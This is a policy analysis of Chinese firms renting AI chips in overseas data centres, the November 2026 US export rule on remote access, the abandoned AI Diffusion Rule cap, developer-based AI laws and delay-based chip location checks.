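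The tenants' identities are partly guesswork. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a customer it describes only as a global technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk thinks is ByteDance. The trade may also be less concentrated than it appears, because large sites are easier to track than a few hundred chips in somebody else's data centre. But if the apparent concentration is roughly right, a regulator could reach most of this trade by dealing with three companies, an advantage Kazakhstan never had with its grey miners.

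### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Cloud companies do not publish how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers, and King knows of none that tells the American government. The estimates therefore start from press reports, company accounts and tender documents. They seem to disagree a great deal, mainly because they divide by different totals:

| Estimate | Rented (H100-equivalents) | Total for comparison | Rented share | Does the total include rented chips? |
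| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.03 million | 2.8 million | 36% | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, all chips | At least 1.2 million | At least 6 million (implied) | About 20% | Yes |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026, chips usable for the most advanced models | 1.2 million | 3.6 million (implied) | About 33% | Yes |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 1 million | 4.6 million | 22% | Yes |
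| Institute for Progress, end of 2027 | 2.8 million | 8.8 million | 32% | Yes |
| King, May 2026 | 0.67 million to 9 million | About 1.1 million (implied) | Adds over 60% at the low end | No |

For its April figure, ChinaTalk added up ranges for known clusters and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. Its total of 2.8 million has a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million, and the range for rented chips alone is 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest single uncertainty is the size of an Oracle cluster in Johor that ByteDance uses.

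A second ChinaTalk calculation, based on the work that Chinese AI systems do, also gave a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but this is weak support because the result depends heavily on one assumption. ChinaTalk estimated that the work needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of all China's chips are in use at any moment. Assuming 10% would have given 5.6 million, and 30% would have given 1.9 million. The method also cannot show how much China rents, because ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies own more than three times the 558,000 H100-equivalents.

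ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of China's computing power that is rented fell from over a third in April to about a fifth in November. The amount rented did not fall; the total grew faster. If the 1.2 million or more H100-equivalents that are rented make up a fifth of the total, China now has access to at least 6 million, more than twice the April figure. New chips account for some of that growth, but ChinaTalk also replaced its model, so the two shares do not show a trend.

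ChinaTalk's higher share of about a third is more relevant to training the most advanced models, because rented chips are in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, counts Chinese-made, legally imported, smuggled and rented chips, and estimates the rented share at 22% for 2026, according to the Russian outlet ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. Singh cites a Nikkei Asia report that gives the institute's estimate as a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The 2027 forecast is probably too high now, because the institute made it before the new rule, when it was still urging Washington to restrict these rentals. The research firm SemiAnalysis, also writing before the rule, expected the data centre capacity that big Chinese companies lease abroad to double by 2029.

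King starts with the total supply, about 20 million H100-equivalents on the market between 2022 and 2025. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that do not run clouds, which leaves 16 million, and then the capacity that American AI developers use, which leaves 11 million. After accounting for the smaller buyers, she estimates that 9 million were available for rent worldwide. Chinese companies could not have rented more than that, but they share the market with every other cloud customer, so the figure is a poor guide to how much they use. Her lower bound of 670,000 is the total of the rentals that journalists have reported, and she thinks the true number is probably close to it.

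King's 60% also looks much higher than the other shares because she compares rented chips with the chips China owns, not with the total. If 60 chips are rented for every 100 owned, rented chips make up 60 of 160, or 37.5%, almost the same as ChinaTalk's April share. Epoch AI's finding that smugglers supplied about a third of China's computing power also leaves rented chips out of the total, so that third can't be added to the rented third.

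With these differences removed, all the central estimates for 2026 are between about 0.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. But the estimates rely on many of the same press reports, so they could all be missing the same hidden rentals.

### What limits a rental

When a company trains a model on rented chips abroad, only instructions, data and progress reports have to travel between countries, so network delay need not prevent large training runs. In April ChinaTalk wrote that delay probably did prevent Chinese companies from using rented chips this way, but by November it counted rented clusters as suitable for training the most advanced models.

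A reader who commented on the April estimate suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle. Since March 2024, a company has needed a government security assessment before sending abroad personal data on more than a million people in a year, or anything that officials class as "important data". A developer that trains on public web pages and computer code can mostly avoid the assessment, but it is harder to avoid for a company that wants to train on its Chinese users' chats or answer their questions from Johor. Foreign clusters are therefore better suited to training and to serving customers outside China.

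China's limits on H200 imports also encourage companies to rent chips abroad. The American licences required the chips to stay in China, according to the newsletter AI Central, so a buyer that Beijing refused could not install them in another country. A company that rents chips in Malaysia avoids both restrictions.

Price has become a strong reason to rent chips abroad rather than smuggle them. Tencent's deal works out at $80,000 per B200, which is $16,000 a year, or $1.83 an hour, if the deal lasts five years. When Tencent signed in late 2025, a smuggled B300 cost about $74,000 in China, not including power and a building. The two routes cost roughly the same, so a large company had little reason to take the legal risk of smuggling. By October 2026, a smuggled B300 cost $350,000. Tencent was paying less than a quarter of that for a somewhat weaker chip, and a supplier ran it.

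Renting also puts the customer's code, data and unfinished models on a machine that someone else controls. Cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor what customers run, but Tan notes that they are technically able to. American law also lets the government collect intelligence from American cloud providers about foreigners, including Chinese developers that rent from them.

The most serious limit on using chips in another country is the risk of losing access to them. Oracle cancelled Tencent's 100,000-chip lease after American officials expressed concern, before any rule required it to. Nvidia also acted before the rule, telling data centre operators in early November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from a single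 customer, probably ByteDance, so it would fail that test if it applied to the owners of data centre buildings.

Under the new American rule, some operators that already serve Chinese companies need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that the developer Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, and that one source expected the restrictions to delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to over a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Both predictions come from unnamed people. Zhipu's model was also already late a week after the rule took effect, so the rule may not be the only cause of the delay.

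The miners who left China in 2021 could ship their machines abroad. A company that rents chips can leave within a day without abandoning any hardware, but it needs another large cluster with free capacity, and the same American rule may apply there too. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Lin quotes, expects the rule to hurt Moonshot and Alibaba more than developers that rely less on data centres abroad.

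### Splitting a training run among sites

A developer can rent chips in more than one place. Ordinary training needs fast links between chips because groups of chips work on different batches of data and combine their results after every step, often every few seconds. To train across distant sites, a developer can instead give each site a full copy of the model, let each site train its copy alone for many steps, and then average the changes from all the sites.

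The time lost to waiting depends on how often the sites exchange their results:

share of time spent computing = (k × t) ÷ (k × t + D/B)

Here t is the time for one step, k is the number of steps between exchanges, D is the amount of data in an exchange and B is the speed of the link. Suppose each step takes five seconds and each parameter takes up two bytes:

| Model and link | Exchange after every step | Exchange after every 100 steps |
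| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 billion parameters, 10 gigabits per second | 24% | 97% |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 10 gigabits per second | 0.1% | 10% |
| 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 gigabits per second | 4% | 82% |

Firms can therefore train small models over an ordinary fast connection, while a model the size of Kimi K3 needs much better links or heavy compression of the data. Besides the waiting, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges of data, so the model learns somewhat less from the same amount of computing. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, is easier to divide, because distant sites can do the practising and send back only the results.

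Companies with their own fibre already train large models this way. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its biggest model, across several data centres. Runs over the public internet are much smaller. In 2024 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model, INTELLECT-1, on three continents. It reported that the chips spent 83% of their time computing, compared with 96% when all of them were in the United States. In March 2026 the developers of Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, described its training as the largest run of this kind. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token), the run took about a seventh of the computing used for DeepSeek V3.

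A rule that counts chips separately at each site would miss a training run split across several sites. The November 2026 rule starts to apply at about 760 H100s. One cluster of that size would take five months to supply the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3. Ten such clusters would take about 18 days, even if they lost 17% of their time, as INTELLECT-1 did. The drafters evidently considered this, because the threshold applies to the combined total of linked data centres as well as to a single one, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

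Adding up linked sites is fairly simple if one company runs them all. It is much harder if a developer rents from several unrelated companies, because each knows only what it has rented out. Tan also warns that customers can hide behind anonymous shell companies, so even a provider with several sites may not realise that two of its customers are the same developer.

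## Can export rules follow the customer as well as the chip?

American export rules now follow the customer, at least outside the United States. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre that rents more than a modest amount of computing power to Chinese firms. The same applies when the customers are firms from Macau or 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. BIS may lack the legal authority for parts of the rule. The rule is only a few weeks old, so the evidence about its effects is mostly cancelled deals, company warnings and one forecast.

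### From destinations to companies

The first American controls on AI chips, in 2022, covered shipments to China, so a Chinese company could still have chips delivered to a subsidiary elsewhere, such as in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that route with a headquarters test, which took effect on 17 November 2023. Under this test, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or an embargoed country such as China.

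The headquarters test almost disappeared by accident. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going to any country. The rule also moved the headquarters test for the most advanced chips into this worldwide requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters began to ask whether the headquarters test still applied.

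The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to answer. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, confirmed that the test still applied everywhere outside the United States, because the test was older than the AI Diffusion Rule. Legitimate data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice".

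The guidance did not mention renting, which the November 2026 rule is meant to restrict. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), said they had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

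### How much can a data centre rent out?

The new section 744.24 of the export regulations sets the limit at 12,000,000 TPP. An article in the National Law Review (2026) gives the H100's TPP as 15,832, so the limit is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96 chips

and the 758th H100 takes a data centre over it. For the B200, at 36,000 TPP, 334 chips are enough.

This is a small amount of hardware. A data centre with 758 H100s would draw about 1.1 megawatts, assuming 10 kilowatts for every eight chips plus 14% for cooling and other overheads. In May 2025 BIS advised exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer have 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit. Tencent's Japanese deal works out at $16,000 a year per B200. At that price, a contract worth about $5.3 million a year would reach the new limit.

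The known rentals far exceed the limit. If the chips are B200s, INF Tech's 2,300 in Indonesia are about seven times the limit, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan are about 45 times the limit.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the limit as applying to the total a data centre provides to all covered companies. Ten Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would therefore put a data centre over the limit, even though none of them could train a large model.

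Computing power at "linked data centres" also counts as one total. Sites are linked if they share resources and workloads as a single system, even if their only connection is digital. To use 100,000 H100s without anyone needing a licence, a developer would have to spread them across at least 133 unlinked sites, which would be unworkable for ordinary training.

Splitting the work among sites under the limit would be less impractical for running a finished model than for training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at one byte per parameter, fits in the memory of 35 H100s, so a site just under the limit could hold at most 21 copies, and fewer once it also stores users' conversations. A company could spread copies over many such sites, but if it balanced user requests among them, BIS might regard the sites as linked.

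### Who has to check the customers?

A seller needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that its chips are going to a data centre over the limit. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. To show that it did not know, a seller must obtain records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including checks on whether anyone from a covered country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the data centre's customers. If the data centre does not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

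Nvidia or a server maker therefore has to check who its customer's customers are and who owns them. This makes it harder for a Chinese company to hide behind a new subsidiary or spin-off, as long as the data centre operator asks the right questions and gets honest answers.

The checks may also have to cover the customer's own clients. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule also applies when a data centre's customer is not Chinese but trains AI models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. A data centre would have to know a lot about a European AI developer's business to rule this out.

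The rule also covers chips already delivered. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys 1,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a Chinese developer later takes over the contract. The chips stay where they are, but BIS treats the change of use as a "transfer" within Malaysia, so the operator needs a licence. This lets BIS use rules about hardware to control a service. Sellers must warn buyers about the licence requirement, according to another National Law Review (2026) article.

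Data centres that already rented "significant" computing power to covered companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS will decide applications case by case. It expects about a hundred more applications a year, ChinaTalk reports, and has not said what factors it will consider.

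The main exemption is for "commercial recommender systems", which rank or suggest products and content for users. The data centre must provide the computing power exclusively for this purpose, the system may not generate new content, and the company relying on the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS. This could matter a great deal for ByteDance, which recommends videos to a huge audience and is probably the largest Chinese renter in Johor. Chips that rank videos can usually also train a language model, so BIS would have to find out what the chips were being used for, which is much harder than finding out who is renting them.

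### The extra licences for five countries

The November rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher in these countries. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports.

Holland & Knight explains that chips going to the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also need a licence, except in transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The UAE is not one of the five, and most summaries of the rule leave it out.

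The American exemption applies only to the country-based licence. Oracle can ship chips to its own site in Indonesia without one, but it needs a licence under section 744.24 if the site provides too much computing power to Tencent. The answer in each case depends on where the machines stand, who owns them and who uses them:

| Machines stand in | Owner is based in | User is based in | Licence needed? |
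| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaysia | China | Anywhere | Yes, under the headquarters test |
| Malaysia | Malaysia | Malaysia | Yes, because of the country |
| Malaysia | United States | Malaysia | No, but the supplier must report monthly |
| Malaysia | United States | China (1,000 H100s) | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| Japan | Japan | China (1,000 H100s) | Yes, under section 744.24 |
| Japan | Japan | China (500 H100s) | Only if this is over half of the data centre's computing power |
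| United States | United States | China (any number) | No |

The 500 H100s in Japan are below the new limit, but BIS now interprets its 2023 headquarters test as covering them in some cases. The test applies to chips exported "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS says this includes chips in a data centre where such a company uses more than half the computing power, even if somebody else owns the chips.

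### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS used to tell cloud companies that its rules did not cover their services. In advice that WilmerHale quotes, it reasoned that a provider of computing power "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". BIS took this position in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

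Members of Congress also thought that BIS needed a new law. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS license remote access to American technology, much as it licenses exports. Dave McCormick, one of the bill's Senate sponsors, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" under current law, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS had lobbied for the bill.

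The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. An earlier version stalled there in 2024. If the Senate does not act before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill. If it became law, BIS would still have to write rules on which chips and customers it covers.

BIS can defend the November rule by arguing that section 744.24 controls chips rather than cloud services, and it has long had the power to attach conditions to a chip sale. This argument works well for new sales, since the buyer learns the conditions before accepting the chips, but less well for chips that a foreign company bought years ago without such conditions. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not even identify which legal prohibition the 90-day licences would lift.

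The reinterpretation of the 2023 test is the most contentious part. BIS says the test "is not, and has never been" limited to companies that receive the chips. If so, some rentals that almost everyone considered lawful were violations all along. Tencent's Japanese deal, for example, might have needed a licence if Tencent used more than half of the data centre. BIS advises companies in this position to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable". BIS also lobbied for a new law, which is hard to explain if it thought the old one already covered the biggest rentals.

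A data centre that won this argument in court might still lose its business, because it will need newer chips within a few years and almost all of the best ones come from companies that must obey BIS. A foreign operator therefore has good reason to comply with a rule it thinks is unlawful.

### What companies did before and after the rule

Several of the largest changes came before the rule:

| Date in 2026 | What happened or emerged |
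| --- | --- |
| Early November | Nvidia has reportedly told cloud partners to limit Chinese business |
| Early November | Moonshot is in talks to rent chips in Europe |
| 4 November | Oracle has cancelled Tencent's lease |
| 12 November | Chinese companies are trying to reserve capacity abroad |
| 15 November | BIS announces the rule |
| 18 November | Tencent expects delays to its next models |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect; Alibaba warns about its plans abroad |

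Oracle's cancelled lease with Tencent would have been worth an estimated $7 billion over five years. Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of American pressure on Oracle. The Financial Times also reported that officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had visited Tencent to ask it to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not verify the story.

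Nvidia reportedly told cloud companies, verbally, to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware, the demand applied worldwide but only to new deals. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied it. A cloud company that complied would keep its Chinese customers below half of its business, close to the level at which BIS later said the 2023 test applied. Nvidia may have known what BIS would say, or its lawyers may have read the 2023 test the same way.

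Moonshot held talks about using clusters of 8,000 or more Blackwell chips in Europe to serve users, after the White House accused it in July of using such chips in Thailand. Another source said Moonshot faced a proposal to pay 30% to 50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer would, because providers feared a ban. Moving from Thailand to Europe would not help Moonshot now, because the limit applies in every foreign country and 8,000 B200s are 24 times over it.

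The rush to reserve capacity may not have achieved much either. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises the Reuters story, which relied on three unnamed people and reported that one large Chinese cloud company had discussed reserving capacity abroad and others had contacted data centres. A contract signed in time would have been exempt from Nvidia's reported policy, but the BIS rule does not exempt existing contracts, so a provider above the limit needs a licence by February even for a lease it signed years ago.

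After the rule came out, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said it "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay training of the company's next models, Hürriyet Daily News reported in *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*. Alibaba said it was still assessing the effect on its data centre plans abroad.

Bankers are also reassessing a loan that Aolani Cloud, a Singapore company, had planned to use to buy Nvidia chips for ByteDance's use, according to Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Doubt that the borrower will still have its main customer in a year is enough to deter a bank, whether or not BIS would win in court. The same article reports that Chinese companies are looking for computing power in the United States and Europe through local companies with no obvious ties to China, which is the kind of arrangement the ownership checks are supposed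 to catch.

The rule's own effect will be difficult to isolate. Chinese companies were already losing access before it existed, because of Nvidia's own policy and pressure on Oracle, so a fall in rentals during 2027 would have several causes.

### ChinaTalk's forecast

ChinaTalk has modelled how long the rule might delay the growth of China's computing power. For example, if China reaches a level in June that it would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months. The model counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including rented ones.

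In the model, every 10 percentage points of China's rented computing power that the rule actually stops add slightly more than a month of delay by the end of 2028. The share that it stops depends on three things:

share stopped = share covered by the rule × share refused a licence × share that does not leak

ChinaTalk thinks the rule covers nearly all of the large rentals that outsiders can see, unless BIS interprets the recommender exemption generously. It is much less sure about licences and leakage. Uncertainty about the share stopped accounts for about half of the spread in its results. The inputs below are made up, and show only how much they matter:

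| | Covered | Refused a licence | Does not leak | Share stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 90% | 80% | 68% | 7 to 8 months |
| Moderate enforcement | 95% | 70% | 70% | 47% | About 5 months |
| Lax enforcement | 60% | 50% | 60% | 18% | About 2 months |

A rough calculation suggests ChinaTalk's figures are plausible but on the high side. Rented chips provide about a third of the computing power China can use for the most advanced models. Losing all of them would leave two thirds, and if that doubled every year, it would take log₂(1.5) ≈ 0.58 years, or about seven months, to return to the original level. ChinaTalk's model implies more than ten months. The difference could come from assuming slower growth, or from assuming that without the rule China would have rented a larger share by 2028.

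Chinese models may fall behind by less than the forecast gap in chips. Chinese developers can learn from work that American companies have published or released, and can train their models on the output of American ones. Both reduce the computing power needed to catch up. But a company still needs chips to serve a model to millions of users, however little computing power it used to train it.

### Chinese customers can still rent in the United States

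A chip in a Virginia data centre has not been exported, so section 744.24 does not apply to it. The rule therefore gives Chinese developers a reason to move their work to the United States. Tan warned of this in May 2026 and argued for closing both routes together, as the Remote Access Security Act would allow. ChinaTalk expects the government to deal with the gap.

The gap is less serious than it sounds if the aim is to keep control. American officials can monitor a data centre in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, and can cut off a customer there without relying on a foreign government. Chinese developers may also struggle to find space, as clusters large enough to train new models would be hard to find in the United States and Europe, industry insiders told the Hindustan Times. But the gap undermines the rule if the aim is to slow Chinese AI development, because a cluster in Virginia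 is as useful to a Chinese developer as one in Johor.

### Can BIS enforce it?

BIS already struggles to enforce its rules on hardware, according to findings Tan cites from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The November rule also covers customers in every foreign country, and BIS has become much slower at processing licences in the last few years.

The rule partly makes up for this by giving most of the work to sellers and data centres, which have the contracts and know who pays. It also helps that so much of the known capacity is in Johor. BIS would be much less effective against customers who rent through intermediaries, as the Megaspeed investigation suggests some may have done.

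Political will to enforce the rule may be scarcer than staff. The Commerce Department has to enforce a rule that other parts of the government wrote. Global News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce for acting late on Megaspeed, and that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Trump left for Asia the day the rule came out, expecting to meet Xi Jinping. A week later, according to ChinaTalk, he successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. This does not prove that Commerce will be lenient, but it can approve as many licences as it likes without changing the rule.

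### Will Malaysia turn to Chinese chips?

Tan also discusses the objection that checking customers will cost foreign data centres money and push them towards Chinese chips, which come without American conditions. The November rule makes such a shift more likely in Malaysia, because a Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for every advanced American chip, while a nearby American competitor with few Chinese customers can get the same chips without one. Many operators in the region also depend on Chinese business. One Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US".

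For now, few data centres outside China can switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips, because Chinese chipmakers cannot meet demand at home and have little to export. A Johor data centre that gave up Nvidia could have willing Chinese customers but no chips to rent to them. The risk that data centres will switch is greater over five years, especially if Huawei's chips prove good enough for the largest training runs. The Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek is already using Huawei's chips to train V5, its next flagship model.

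Host governments may not resist as much as Tan feared. Three days before the rule's release, Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would not let anyone use it to get around export controls. But a government can support action against smuggling and still object to the much larger claim that another country may decide whom its data centres serve.

### What Washington could lose

While Chinese developers rented American chips, the United States could threaten to cut off their access, and its intelligence agencies could collect information from American cloud companies. Tan reports the argument that the government can use this threat only once, and that using it too early gives up future leverage for a small gain.

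The loss of information is easy to exaggerate, because cloud companies apparently did not report their Chinese rentals to Washington, and many of them were not American. BIS could see more of the market than it ever has through licence applications, monthly reports and recommender filings, as long as companies keep applying, which they would have no reason to do if BIS refused everyone.

Case-by-case licensing also gives the government some leverage, because it could approve a rental for one company and refuse another, or offer approvals in trade talks. The risk is that China can bargain too. In 2025 the United States extended some of its export controls to subsidiaries with majority Chinese owners, another rule based on who owns the customer. China responded with sweeping restrictions on exports of rare earths, which it could risk because it makes 93% of the world's magnets, and both governments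 then suspended their measures for a year. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry complained of "long-arm jurisdiction" and promised "necessary measures". A developer in Beijing with a lease in Johor may reasonably hope that the next trade deal will let it keep the lease.

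## Can licences or location checks keep AI compute in one place?

Licences and location checks can make AI chips harder to move, but nobody has yet tried either on a large scale. The United States designed a licensing system that would have capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import, then dropped it before it took effect. Location checks can help catch smuggled chips, but a chip rented remotely by someone abroad still passes because it hasn't moved. California, New York and the EU instead regulate AI developers wherever their chips are.

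### A cap for most of the world

Kazakhstan licenses miners within its own borders, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have used American export licences to limit computing power in other countries. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule would keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and closely allied countries.

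The rule divided countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Britain and Germany, faced almost no limits. China and other countries under American arms embargoes stayed under the existing restrictions. Every other country got an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS would normally approve licences up to that total and refuse them beyond it.

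At 15,832 TPP per chip, the allocation comes to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

which would need a data centre of about 71 megawatts, less than the average new American one. Even this was enough to train a powerful model. If the chips run at 40% of their top speed for 16-bit calculations, 49,900 H100s take about two months to perform 10²⁶ operations, the amount at which the rule began to control exports of trained models.

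The cap was also much looser than it looked, because vetted companies and small buyers had allowances of their own:

| Buyer | Chips allowed in one middle-tier country |
| --- | --- |
| Country's default allocation | About 50,000 H100s over three years |
| Country that gives Washington security commitments | Up to about 100,000 H100s |
| Small buyer | About 1,700 a year |
| "National" trusted operator | Up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027 |
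| "Universal" trusted operator | Just under 7% of the company's own chips |

The figure for countries with security commitments is derived from Mondaq's report that they could double their allocation. The figures for small buyers and national operators come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

Universal operators had to be headquartered in the United States or another top-tier country and keep at least 75% of their advanced chips in top-tier countries. American operators also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. The five largest American owners now have an average of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents each. Seven percent of that would be 196,000, almost four times a country's default allocation. The rule therefore mainly limited how much computing power a country could host without an operator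 that the US government trusted.

Small purchases did not count towards the country's total, so 30 companies that each bought the exempt maximum in one year would together have imported more than the country's three-year allocation. BIS would have had to work out whether the 30 companies were really separate.

### What became of the cap

The Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to start complying. The Commerce Department argued that it would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reported. BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026, in the same document that introduced the new rule on renting chips. BIS wrote there that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA.

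Chip and AI executives opposed the cap from the start, as did European officials, who feared losing access to chips. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* points out that Israel, Iceland and much of Eastern Europe were also left out. Because the cap limited so many friendly countries, the sellers had many allies in their campaign against it, and a single change of government ended it.

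No country ever reached a cap, so none of this shows whether one would have worked. A cap would probably have changed where data centres were built. In 2026, sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents, seven times the combined three-year default allocations of Malaysia and Indonesia. The operators could have grown that fast only as trusted operators, and BIS would have had a say in their customers first. Because chips were scarce everywhere, many of those refused to Johor would have gone to the United States and its allies, which was the aim of the rule.

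The rule that replaced it has no national totals, but it keeps some pressure on host governments. The Vanguard USA reports that BIS can add countries to the five that already need extra licences, and that the Commerce Department may respond to governments that tolerate evasion by restricting imports or blacklisting companies.

### Laws that follow the developer

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make the largest AI developers publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. The EU AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. It adds stricter ones, such as testing for and reducing serious risks, for the most powerful models. None of the three depends on where a developer trains its model:

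| | What brings a developer under the law | Does training elsewhere escape it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties also require over $500 million in yearly revenue | No |
| RAISE Act | Much the same size tests, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Not if people in New York can use the model |
| EU AI Act | Offering a general-purpose model in the EU; above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk" | Not if the model is on sale in the EU |

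A training run takes the same number of operations in Texas as in Malaysia, so moving it does not bring a model under the compute threshold. Training the model through a small subsidiary does not help in California either, because SB 53 adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

This argument came up in 2024 over SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that the governor vetoed. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that leaving would achieve nothing because the bill would apply to any company doing business in California. He was right about the law. A company could have left anyway to punish the state or gain leverage in lobbying, but it would have lost its staff and still had to comply.

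A developer can avoid the EU's duties by not selling in Europe, but that costs much more than moving servers, and Californian law still applies. SB 53 even covers some models that a company never releases, because large developers must summarise for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

There is no documented case of a developer moving chips or a training run to escape any of these laws. Companies have withheld products from Europe, though mainly over other laws. Google launched its Bard chatbot in the EU about four months later than in Britain and the United States, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised questions. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after an order from Italy's data protection regulator. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would keep its next multimodal model, which handles images as well as text,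 out of the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Axios reported that the dispute was about using Europeans' data for training, not about the AI Act.

In each case the company changed who could use the product, and the location of its chips made no difference. Google and OpenAI both returned to the market, so these were more delays than departures. These cases suggest that a large market has power over developers that want to sell there. A market has much less power over a company with no office, assets or paying customers in the jurisdiction, such as a foreign developer that puts its model online for anyone to download. California could find such a developer in breach but have no practical way to collect a fine.

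### How a chip can prove where it is

The export controls described earlier depend on chips staying where their buyers said they would be. Satellite positioning cannot reliably confirm this, because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.

The leading alternative measures delay. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves which chip is answering, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so

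greatest possible distance = speed of light × time for the round trip ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a server in Singapore that queries a chip there would wait at least 13 milliseconds for a reply. A chip in Johor could reply in a millisecond or two. A reply within 13 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not in China.

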